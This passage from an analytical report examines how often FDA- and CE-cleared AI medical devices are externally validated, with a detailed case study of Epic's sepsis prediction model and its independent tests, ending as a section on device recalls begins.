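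Where companies did report a study, they often gave few details. Windecker and colleagues couldn't tell the design of 259 of the 505 studies, and found a sensitivity figure in only 183. Most of the accuracy figures were above 0.80. A few devices combined a high AUC with a very low sensitivity or specificity, which can happen when a model ranks patients well but the company sets the alarm threshold too high or too low.

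Chouffani El Fassi, Henderson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 521 authorizations and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them (43%). A university news release, *Almost half of FDA-approved AI medical devices are not trained on real…* (Daniels, 2024), describes their method. Its headline wrongly mentions training; the study examined how companies tested their devices. The researchers counted 144 devices as retrospectively validated and 148 as prospectively validated, apparently including 22 tested in randomized trials. They did not accept tests on computer-generated or "phantom" images, which don't come from real patients.

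IntuitionLabs also cites a 2025 review of 691 devices, fewer than 1% of which had results on patients' health. Six had data from a randomized trial, reported as 1.6% because only 368 of the devices had summaries that gave a study design. Six is 0.9% of all 691. *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices* (Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues, 2026), a larger but less detailed review, covered 1,016 devices and found that fewer than 20% cited prospective validation data.

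The lowest figures come from Lunde, whose team linked 34 of 1,357 devices to registered trials. The 12 peer-reviewed publications the team found all belong to those 34. Only three trials had a main outcome that patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or the ability to carry out daily activities. Another 28 measured accuracy or some other substitute, and three measured effects on hospital workflow. The trials were also small, with only nine enrolling more than 500 people and nine enrolling fewer than 100. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34, so little of this testing was independent.

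An accuracy study at a hospital the developer has never worked with is good external validation even if nobody records whether patients lived longer. The figure of three devices, which many news reports have repeated, is about patient outcomes, a harder question than whether a product works outside the developer's own data.

### Why the counts disagree

The table compares the share of devices for which each team found prospective testing.

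| Devices counted | Latest authorizations included | Share with prospective testing |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2020 | 3% |
| 521 | before the study's publication in 2024 | 28% |
| 691 | July 2023 | 8% |
| 903 | August 2024 | 6% |
| 1,016 | December 2024 | under 20% |
| 1,357 | December 2025 | 2.5% |

All six teams relied heavily on public FDA documents. The FDA says the public summaries leave out most of the information that a company may submit. In *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, members of Lunde's team acknowledged that missing public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep". But doctors and hospitals can't read the unpublished material, so it doesn't help them choose a product.

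Lunde's method misses more trials than the others because it depends on registration numbers. The team used a program to collect trial registration numbers for ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, from the FDA's 510(k) summaries, then searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for articles carrying the same numbers. This method would normally miss trials that companies started after clearance, because the summaries were written beforehand. It would also miss unregistered studies and papers that didn't give the number. The team acknowledges that it may have undercounted for reasons like these.

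The number of devices found to have published papers depends heavily on the search method. Lunde's team found peer-reviewed papers for 12 of 1,357 devices (0.9%). The researchers who reviewed 691 devices searched by product, manufacturer and institution name instead, and found papers for 272 (39.4%). Their share is more than 40 times as high, partly because they accepted any paper that analyzed a device's performance, while Lunde's team looked for papers from registered trials.

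The gap is similar in radiology, where Lunde's team linked only 0.3% of devices to a registered trial. In the earlier study of 717 devices, 5% had been tested prospectively.

Windecker and colleagues found that 6% of devices had prospective testing, while Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues found 28%. Most of the difference is probably due to the two teams defining a prospective study differently. Missing details about study design probably explain only part of it. Windecker and colleagues identified the design of 246 studies, and 53 of these (22%) were prospective. If the same share of the 259 studies whose design they couldn't identify were prospective, about 109 of the 903 devices (12%) would have had prospective testing. To reach 28%, nearly four in five of the unidentified studies would have to be prospective.

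The counts also depend on how product updates are treated, because a new version of an old product can be a separate entry on the FDA's list. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* separates ordinary 510(k) applications from "special" ones, a shorter process for companies that modify their own cleared devices. Twelve of the 61 devices that went through the ordinary process (20%) had no clinical testing, compared with four of the seven that went through the special process (57%). Seven devices are too few for a reliable percentage, but the difference makes sense, because a company may have tested the original product and seen no need to test a small change. Some of the "untested" entries in the larger counts are probably new versions of existing products. GE HealthCare alone has 120 radiology authorizations, according to IntuitionLabs, and some of these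 are probably for related products.

The 56% from Windecker and colleagues is the best measure of how often companies have publicly reported any test on patients' data, though the documents were unclear for another 20%. Lunde's 2.5% is a measure of how often a doctor who starts from the FDA's documents can find a registered trial, and only three devices had such a trial that measured a benefit to patients. The 39% from the review of 691 devices is a better guide to how often anyone has published anything about a product.

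None of these figures is the share of products that were externally validated. The closest information is the number of hospitals involved. In the review of 691 devices, the summaries gave this number for only 127, with a median of four. A test at four hospitals is still internal if the same four supplied the training data, and readers often can't check this from the summaries. Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, a member of Lunde's team, told AuntMinnie that buyers should ask the company for the trial's registration number and main outcome, and ask whether the patients resembled their own and whom the company excluded.

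### Published evidence in Europe

The EU doesn't publish the evidence behind a CE mark, so European researchers have had to start from the scientific literature. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, identified 100 CE-marked AI products for radiology that were on sale in 2020. They looked for papers on each product by searching PubMed for product and company names, checking company websites and asking the companies directly. They found no papers for 64 of the 100 products.

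A paper counted if it was peer-reviewed, applied the product to data from living people and reported results on data that the developer hadn't used for training. Held-back data from the developer's own hospital could meet that last condition, so the 36 products with papers had not necessarily been tested externally. But when van Leeuwen and colleagues combined all the papers about each product, they found that most of the 36 had been tested on data from several centers.

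Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, repeated the count for products on sale in March 2023. In the comparison below, a paper is independent if the company did not help write or fund it.

| | 2020 count | 2023 count |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 100 | 173 |
| Products with at least one paper | 36% | 66% |
| Products with a paper on clinical or economic effects | 18% | 31% |
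| Papers (for 2023, only those new since the first count) | 237 | 421 |
| Independent papers | 49% | 45% |
| Papers with a prospective design | 19% | 16% |
| Papers using data from more than one center | 30% | 41% |
| Papers using data from more than one country | 15% | 11% |

The share of products with evidence nearly doubled in three years, but the papers improved less. More of them used data from several centers, an increase too large to attribute to chance, while the declines in independent, prospective and multinational studies were small enough to be random variation. "Clinical or economic effects" is a broad category that includes both studies of patients' health and studies of whether radiologists read scans more accurately with the software.

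Some of the improvement comes from products getting older, because research takes time. Of the 94 products whose launch dates van Leeuwen and colleagues knew, 64 had come out since the start of 2018. Antonissen and colleagues found that among the 85 products in both counts, the share with a paper rose from 39% to 81%. Weak products may also have disappeared, since 13 of the original products were no longer sold or listed by 2023.

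But age and disappearances don't seem to be the whole explanation. The percentages imply that about 114 of the 173 products had a paper in 2023, including about 69 of the 85 older products and about 45, or roughly half, of the 88 newly listed ones. The newly listed products had mostly been on the market for about as long as the typical product in the 2020 count, when only 36% had a paper. If that comparison is fair, newer companies are publishing earlier than their predecessors did. It would be less fair if many of the newly listed products were old ones that the first team had missed.

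The proportion of independent papers is high compared with Lunde's trials, nearly all of which had company sponsors. Cost is a likely reason, since a university team can run a product on its own hospital's old scans for little money, whereas a registered trial usually needs a sponsor. The 45% is a share of papers, not products, so a few popular products could account for much of it. Of the 272 American devices with published research in the review of 691, 160 had only one or two papers and 24 had at least ten.

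### How products perform on new patients

In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) used existing studies to compare how 86 deep learning algorithms for reading medical images performed on internal and external data. Performance was lower on the external data for 70 of them (81%). It fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 (49%), and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%).

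A drop of 0.10 is large. If a model's AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the share of patient pairs it puts in the wrong order rises from one in ten to one in five. Still, half of the algorithms lost less than 0.05, and 16 lost nothing, so outside testing doesn't usually show that a product is useless. The drops were also smaller than in the cardiovascular models Van Calster and colleagues describe, where the median AUC fell by 0.12.

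These results may understate or overstate how well commercial products perform. Many of the algorithms were research projects that nobody sold, and a company has more reason than a university to make its software work on different scanners. But the review could include only algorithms with published external tests. Developers may not have published poor results, and untested products may perform worse than the algorithms in the review.

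A direct comparison of commercial products avoids some of these problems. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven algorithms from five companies for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. The researchers ran them on 311,604 images from 23,724 US veterans screened in Seattle or Atlanta between 2006 and 2018. They compared the results with the original readings by the veterans' health service and, for a smaller set of images, with new readings in which experts settled disagreements.

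Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, and specificity from 60% to 84%. If 200 people in a screening program needed a referral, the least sensitive algorithm would miss about 98 of them and the most sensitive about 28. According to the original readings, 6% to 17% of the patients an algorithm passed as healthy should have been referred.

The original readings were sometimes wrong, so some of the algorithms' apparent errors were the human graders' mistakes. On the images that experts reread, two algorithms were more sensitive than the human graders, and a third had about the same sensitivity and specificity. But most of the seven did no better than the graders, and one was significantly less sensitive to the most advanced form of the disease, detecting 74% of cases.

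The differences in performance between products matter more to a buyer than the average. All seven did the same task on the same patients, and a hospital that chose badly would miss more than three times as many cases as one that chose well. Hospitals couldn't have used this study to choose, because the researchers didn't reveal which result belonged to which company. Taking part was voluntary, and companies that doubted their products had good reason to stay out. The results are several years old, and the companies may have improved their software since.

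Products can also do well in demanding tests. Antonissen and colleagues mention MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening whose results came out after their search ended. The trial randomly assigned about 80,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening in which AI helped decide which scans needed a second reader. In the first results, published in 2023, screening detected 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the standard group, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. Antonissen and colleagues add that evidence of this quality is still concentrated in breast imaging.

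Other tests are harder to interpret. Lunde cites studies of Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. Its recommendations matched doctors' decisions in 33% of cases in Denmark and in 12% of stomach cancer cases in China. A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the program was wrong, because the studies compared it with local practice instead of with how patients fared, and doctors in different countries follow different guidelines and can prescribe different drugs.

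### Whether the numbers point to competition

A low rate of external testing can't show why companies skip validation, because all the explanations predict it. Lunde's team blames several causes: companies gain by reaching the market quickly, investors value FDA clearance more than proof of benefit, trials are expensive, the 510(k) process doesn't require them, and software may be out of date before a trial ends. The team presents these causes as connected and doesn't rank them. It also didn't compare AI products with other medical devices. If makers of other 510(k) devices run just as few trials, competition between AI companies isn't needed to explain the shortage.

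The payment part of this argument is also open to doubt. Lunde's team writes that insurers cover cleared devices even without evidence that they help patients, which would reward companies for getting clearance and doing no further testing. But according to a mid-2024 trade report quoted by IntuitionLabs, Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, had assigned payment for only about ten AI devices. If most products earn nothing directly from insurers even after clearance, companies may be skipping trials because they don't expect to recover the cost.

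Differences between groups of products are more informative than the overall rate. Radiology is by far the most crowded field, and Lunde's team found fewer trials per device there than in any other specialty except one very small one.

| Specialty | Share of devices linked to a registered trial | Number of devices |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller specialties combined | 14.8% | 13 of 88 |
| Neurology | 9.7% | 6 of 62 |
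| Cardiovascular | 9.5% | 12 of 126 |
| Radiology | 0.3% | 3 of 1,059 |
| Anesthesiology | 0% | 0 of 22 |

Both the competition explanation and the cost explanation predict this pattern. Hospitals store millions of old scans, so a radiology company can test its software cheaply without enrolling anyone, while a company with a new heart monitor may have to record new data from patients. The size of the gap between radiology and cardiovascular medicine also depends on Lunde's strict method. If we used the 5% from the earlier study of radiology devices, radiology would have about half the cardiovascular rate instead of a thirtieth of it. The zero for anesthesiology is weak evidence of a lower rate, because even if its true rate were the same as in cardiovascular medicine, there would be about a one in nine chance of finding no trials among 22 devices.

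Within radiology, the number of competing products doesn't predict the amount of evidence very well. In Europe, van Leeuwen and colleagues counted 38 products for the brain and nervous system and 31 for the chest, the two largest groups. Three years later, Antonissen and colleagues found that chest imaging had the most products with evidence of clinical or economic effects, whereas most brain products had only basic accuracy studies or none. They suggest this is because many brain programs measure the volume of a structure, which is hard to connect to a patient's recovery, while chest programs often look for a specific disease and can draw on standard collections of images. If they are right, the type of task can matter more than the number of competitors.

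Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The number of new AI radiology products in Europe fell from 44 in 2020 to 24 in 2021 and 4 in 2022, while the share of products with published evidence rose. Fewer new rivals could have given companies more time to test. But stricter EU device regulation took effect in May 2021, and Antonissen and colleagues think that this regulation and declining investor interest both reduced the number of new products. The same regulation demands more clinical evidence, so it could explain the rise in published evidence at least as well as reduced competition could. Older products had more time to accumulate research, and this effect can't be separated from the other two.

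As the US market became more crowded, reporting improved in some ways and worsened in others. In the review of 691 devices, 36% of those authorized since 2021 had summaries that reported efficacy, compared with 24% of earlier ones. But the share that reported safety assessment results fell from 37% to 13%. A race to market alone would explain the drop in safety reporting but not the rise in efficacy reporting. The FDA had called for more openness in 2021, so companies may have reported more efficacy results without doing more tests. The share of devices with a peer-reviewed paper fell from 44% to 32%, but researchers had less time to study the newer ones.

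These counts include very few comparisons between types of company, which would help answer the question. Windecker and colleagues sorted companies by region, not by size, age or number of rivals. Lunde's team recorded who sponsored each trial. Companies ran nearly all of them, but the data don't show whether start-ups ran fewer than large manufacturers. None of the teams compared products for a task with many sellers, such as detecting strokes on scans, with products for a similar task with only one or two sellers.

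## What happened with the Epic sepsis model?

Counts of products show that companies report little outside testing, but not why a particular company tested as much or as little as it did. The history of Epic's sepsis model gets closer to an answer. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals were using it by June 2021, when a medical journal published a large independent test in which it performed much worse than in Epic's own tests. Epic has since replaced that version, and outsiders have tested both at enough hospitals to show what went wrong and how much of it the company has fixed.

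### How the model worked and why hospitals adopted it

Hospitals had good reasons to want a sepsis alarm. About one in three patients who die in an American hospital has sepsis, and early treatment saves lives, but the condition is hard to recognize as it develops. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), adds that federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates.

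The first version of Epic's model is a penalized logistic regression, a much simpler method than the neural networks that read scans. It multiplies each piece of information about a patient by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. The penalty keeps weights small unless the training data strongly support larger ones, which reduces overfitting. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes from the patient's record, including test results and medications, and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8 (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*).

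Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company's fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 at three sites. These were apparently the same health systems, which would make this an internal validation.

The weakness was in the model's labels. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers who later tested the model, told the policy institute that Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab tests. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognize sepsis. It also used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment.

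Hospitals adopted the model anyway. Epic didn't charge for it, and hospitals that used Epic's record system already had most of what they needed to run it. The FDA's rules on decision support software also left it unclear whether such a score needed review.

Some hospitals also had a financial reason to adopt Epic's algorithms. In July 2021 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for doing so. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* summarizes the investigation. Under an "honor roll" program that Epic started in 2017, hospitals that began using its predictive algorithms and made other technical upgrades could receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Epic replied that the program was voluntary, and that hospitals needed a sepsis model to join but could use another vendor's or one they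 had built themselves.

That is a reasonable answer to the charge that Epic paid hospitals to choose its model over a rival's. But a hospital that wanted the money and had no sepsis model could qualify most easily by switching on the free one. The program also seems to have rewarded hospitals for using a model, regardless of how well it worked on their patients. Glenn Cohen, who directs a health law center at Harvard, told STAT that Epic hadn't published the criteria, so this is hard to confirm.

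### The Michigan test

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model at Michigan Medicine, which hadn't supplied any of the training data. The study covered 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. It counted a stay as sepsis if the patient met surveillance criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or had diagnosis codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours of each other. By this definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%).

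The AUC was 0.63, far below the 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's fact sheet.

Wong, Otles and colleagues counted a score of 6 or higher as an alert. They reported 6,971 hospital stays with an alert and 1,709 missed cases of sepsis. The other numbers in the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
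| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model alerted on 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It alerted on 6,971 patients in total, so its positive predictive value was 12%, and staff would have had to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. An alert raised a patient's chance of having sepsis from 7% to 12%, and the absence of an alert lowered it only to 5%, which gave nurses little reason to feel reassured.

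Many of the 843 patients didn't need the alert because their doctors were already treating them. The alert might have helped only the 183 who had not received antibiotics in time, which is one patient for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

### Epic's reply

Epic told Tech Brew (2021), a technology newsletter, that the researchers had studied a hypothetical case and left out the validation and tuning a hospital must do before using the model. In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said a higher threshold would be appropriate for doctors and nurses because it would reduce false positives.

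Epic's argument about thresholds is weak. Michigan's threshold of 6 was within the range Epic suggested. A higher one would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would have missed at least as many cases, and the model was already missing two-thirds of them. It also could not have improved the AUC, which measures ranking across all possible thresholds. Epic's other argument matters more to the question of who should test the model, because it makes validation the customer's job. A hospital that follows this advice may discover that the model works badly there, but only after Epic has distributed it to other hospitals.

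Epic had a better case on the definition of sepsis. Singh said that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis and that the two sides differed over when sepsis begins. Another study, which identified sepsis from diagnosis codes as Epic had, found an AUC of 0.83 across 11,512 hospital stays, at the top of Epic's range. So Epic probably reported its figures honestly, but it measured something easier to predict and less useful to a hospital. An alarm that goes off just after a doctor orders antibiotics for sepsis may count as correct under Epic's definition, but the doctor learns nothing new from it.

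The company also told Becker's that deaths from sepsis had fallen by 22% at Prisma Health and 7% at Yale after they adopted the model. In September 2021, Epic (2021) publicized an independent study that had found faster antibiotic treatment and better outcomes. These results deserve some weight, since even an inaccurate alarm can help if it makes staff check on patients sooner. But the death rate can also fall for other reasons. Hospitals often retrain staff when they adopt an alarm. And if alerts lead doctors to diagnose milder cases, the death rate among patients with sepsis goes down even if no lives are saved.

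### Was the model following the doctors?

Kamran and colleagues tested how much the model depended on what doctors had already done. They used 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine from 2018 to 2020, including 3,766 in which the patient developed sepsis. The hospital had already stored the model's scores during normal operations, so the researchers only had to retrieve and analyze the data, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

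The researchers took each patient's highest score and calculated the model's accuracy in three ways, each time leaving out more of the later predictions. In the strictest version, they counted only predictions made before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, meaning an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
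|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. Blood cultures made the most difference, with the AUC at 0.53 when Kamran and colleagues counted only predictions from before staff ordered one. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff placed at least one of the four orders before the patient met the formal criteria, so the strictest test reflects the usual situation.

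The 0.47 figure may still understate the model's accuracy. Doctors order lactate tests and fluids for other reasons, and a doctor who has ordered a test hasn't necessarily decided on a diagnosis, so an alert at that point could still help. Early predictions also rely on less data. Using each patient's highest score also skews the comparison, because longer stays give the model more chances to produce a high score by accident. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of five hours after admission, while patients without it stayed a median of 86 hours. The accuracy that matters to a doctor is probably between 0.47 and 0.62, which would still be poor.

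### How much the results varied between hospitals

One hospital's results may not apply to others, and Michigan Medicine treats unusually sick patients. A 2023 research letter covered nine hospitals in one network. Malcom reports in a Michigan Medicine news article, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

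*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) includes figures for each hospital, which the researchers later provided. AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across more than 800,000 admissions. The two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis had some of the lowest AUCs, at 0.54 and 0.56, while the two with the least sepsis (4% and 5%) both reached 0.72. The two hospitals with the weakest results together had about three in five of all the sepsis cases.

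Some hospitals adopted the model even after the criticism. Harris Health, a public health system in Houston, switched on the first version in December 2022, 18 months after the Michigan results. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 emergency visits there in 2023. Within Epic's recommended six-hour window, sensitivity was 15% and positive predictive value was 8%. Counting sepsis at any time during the visit or the hospital stay that followed raised the figures to about 42% and 31%, but in half of the cases with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis had begun.

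Ostermayer and colleagues also cite a 2019 preprint, which they describe as Epic's own analysis, on the model's accuracy in a regional health system. Hospitals therefore had some public evidence before 2021, though little of it was clearly independent.

### The new version

Epic released a second version in 2022. According to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it with patients. It also replaced its definition of when sepsis begins with a more widely accepted one. The new model combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of earlier ones. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends training on at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters.

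Local training makes external validation harder to define. Each hospital gets a slightly different model, so good results at one hospital are weaker evidence that the model will work at another. A hospital that trains the model on its old records and tests it on new patients is also closer to doing temporal validation, even if its researchers have no connection to Epic.

Andrew Wong, the first author of the 2021 study, also worked on the largest test of this kind, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). It covered 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four health systems, each of which had trained the model on its own records. For comparison, the researchers set the alarm threshold at each health system to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

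| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 and positive predictive values between 7% and 14%. Its best AUC was far above the 0.63 from 2021, probably in part because this study included emergency patients, many of whom were clearly not septic. Comparing the new version's AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 directly with that 0.63 would therefore exaggerate the improvement.

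The new model also depends much less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. In the cases the model caught, its median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order, depending on the site. This time, the AUCs Epic had reported, 0.83 to 0.86, were also close to the study's results.

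The last row of the table is less encouraging. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of the cases. If the model caught 60% of the rest, it caught about 42% of all sepsis cases. The excluded patients were already ill on arrival, so doctors may have recognized sepsis in many of them without help, but a hospital that expected the model to catch 60% of all cases would be disappointed.

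False alarms also remain common. To find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, using an eight-hour pause as an example. But a pause after a false alarm can silence a later, correct alert. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour pause in Boston, the AUC across all predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

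Tuttle and colleagues used the model without local training, and its AUC of 0.86 per patient was within the range of the four locally trained versions. This raises some doubt about how much local training adds, but we can't be sure because the hospitals and patients differed. The definition of sepsis also still affects the results. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, a locally trained model scored highest under Sepsis-3, a widely used definition. Tuttle and colleagues report that Epic used the same definition to develop the second version.

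Hospitals had again adopted the model widely before anyone published an independent test at several health systems. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and the four-system study came out in February 2026. The consequences were milder this time because the model was better and Epic was telling hospitals to test it locally.

### Epic's other models and a university's alternative

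If Epic's incentives had led it to exaggerate, its other models should show the same gap between its own figures and independent ones. Patel and colleagues at Northwell Health in New York looked for this gap by combining 22 independent studies of Epic's tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients.

| What the model predicts | Epic's AUC | Independent AUC | Independent studies |
|---|---|---|---|
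| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Death within about a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

Epic's figures were higher in every row, but by very different amounts. The gap was tiny for the deterioration model, which predicts unplanned moves to intensive care or death. Hospitals record those events in much the same way, but they disagree about who has sepsis. The gap for the end-of-life model looks larger than it is because two of the three studies included only cancer patients, who are harder to tell apart by risk of death. In the third, which covered older adults in general, the AUC was 0.82, still well below Epic's 0.89.

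The sepsis figure of 0.65 is based on less evidence than it seems. Nine of its 11 sets of results come from the research letter on one hospital network. The other two are the Michigan studies, whose dates overlap, so Patel and colleagues must have counted many of the same patients twice. They also left out papers that didn't report an AUC, such as the Houston study. These problems make 0.65 a rough estimate, but correcting them wouldn't close the gap with Epic's figures.

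Epic told TechTarget that most of the studies tested its first-generation models. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson cited the four-system study and said the company already advises customers to validate and customize its models locally.

A model with a good AUC can still miss most of the patients it is meant to identify. Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's score for predicting opioid use disorder or overdose at three large health systems. Its AUC was 0.815, but it flagged only 185 of the 2,362 patients who later had one of these problems (8%). Hospitals can also get good results from a model with modest accuracy, because the response to an alert may matter as much as the model. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports that a hospital group reduced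 mortality by 18% by connecting Epic's deterioration score to automatic calls for an emergency team.

Sepsis Watch is a useful comparison because its developer, Duke University's health system, was not defending a share of the record-system market. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine learning model* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on about 205,000 patient encounters at Summa Health, a community health system. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.96 at all four sites, higher and more consistent than that of the second version of Epic's model at the four sites where it was tested.

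But the two studies covered different patients, and people from Duke took part in the Summa test, so it was external but not fully independent. Sepsis Watch also produces false alarms. Valan and colleagues also reported an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.18 to 0.25, which is roughly the average positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity. That isn't obviously better than the positive predictive value of 13% to 26% that Epic's new model had at a single level of sensitivity.

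### A race or a captive market?

Epic had competitors in 2018, including other record-system companies and universities with their own sepsis models. Its payments to hospitals show that it wanted them to adopt its algorithms quickly. Both facts are consistent with a race, but the timing doesn't fit very well. The training data ended in 2015 and the model came out in 2018, so Epic had about three years to test it on another customer's patients. Such a test could have been quick and cheap. A hospital can run a model silently for a few months, as the Boston hospitals did with the second version, then compare the stored scores with what happened to the patients. Epic seems unlikely to have lost customers by waiting for the results, since those most likely to use the model already had its record system.

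The honor roll is also an odd way to compete with other sepsis models, because a hospital could qualify by using a rival's. It makes more sense if Epic was competing to sell record systems. A free sepsis alarm makes a record system more attractive, and buyers may notice whether one is included without being able to tell how good it is. That kind of competition could weaken testing even if nobody was in a hurry.

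Lock-in explains more of what happened afterwards. Epic held 42% of the US acute care market in 2024, according to TechTarget, and replacing a record system because of one bad model would make little sense. A hospital could keep Epic's records and buy a rival's sepsis model, but the title of a May 2026 STAT article, *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*, suggests that better accuracy still isn't enough to win customers. The article describes new models from start-ups, so Epic may now face more competition than it did in 2018.

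The first version's continued use is weaker evidence of lock-in than it appears. More than 100 organizations were still using it in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. But Epic had offered a better version since 2022, so being tied to Epic doesn't explain why they kept the old one. Some may have lacked the staff or the 35,000 encounters needed for local training. Others may not have known how poorly the old model performed on their own patients.

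Lock-in also doesn't easily explain why Epic rebuilt the model. If its customers were going to stay regardless, Epic had little to lose by leaving the model alone. Yet the year after the bad results, it released a new version that addressed the main criticisms. STAT reports that doctors had learned to ignore the alerts and that some hospitals had turned them off, which would have worried a company that wanted people to use its algorithms. In terms of the two-company example, there was some exposure penalty even for a dominant supplier, but Epic faced it only after outsiders had published their results.

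The original decision has a simpler explanation. Epic had tested the model on its own data and got a good result, and no regulator clearly required anything more. Customers could read the fact sheet but could not easily check it. Lu (2022) compared Epic's documentation with 15 sets of reporting guidelines and found that it included most of the commonly requested items, with gaps on reliability and fairness. Even complete documentation would have repeated the AUC that Epic had measured against the wrong target.

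Epic's deterioration model is the best evidence against putting too much weight on competition or lock-in. Epic offered it to the same hospitals under the same market conditions, and independent researchers found almost exactly the accuracy Epic had claimed. The sepsis model failed mainly because Epic chose poor labels and included doctors' treatment decisions in the model's inputs. Market pressure may help explain why nobody caught those mistakes before hundreds of hospitals had started using the model.

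## Do recalls and injury reports point to haste?

Recall records and injury reports cover hundreds of products, so they allow a broader check on whether companies hurry than Epic's history alone. If companies release products too early, users should find faults soon after launch, and the companies under the most pressure should have the most faults.

A recall is a company's correction or removal of a device already on the market. It can be as small as a software update, and it doesn't prove that the device harmed anyone. The FDA sorts recalls into three classes, from Class I, for faults that could well cause serious injury or death, to Class III, for faults unlikely to hurt anyone.

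### How often companies recall AI devices

In November 2024, Lee and colleagues searched the FDA's recall database for 950 AI devices the agency had authorized and found recalls for 60 of them (6.3%). They counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, which gave 182 events, or about three per recalled device.

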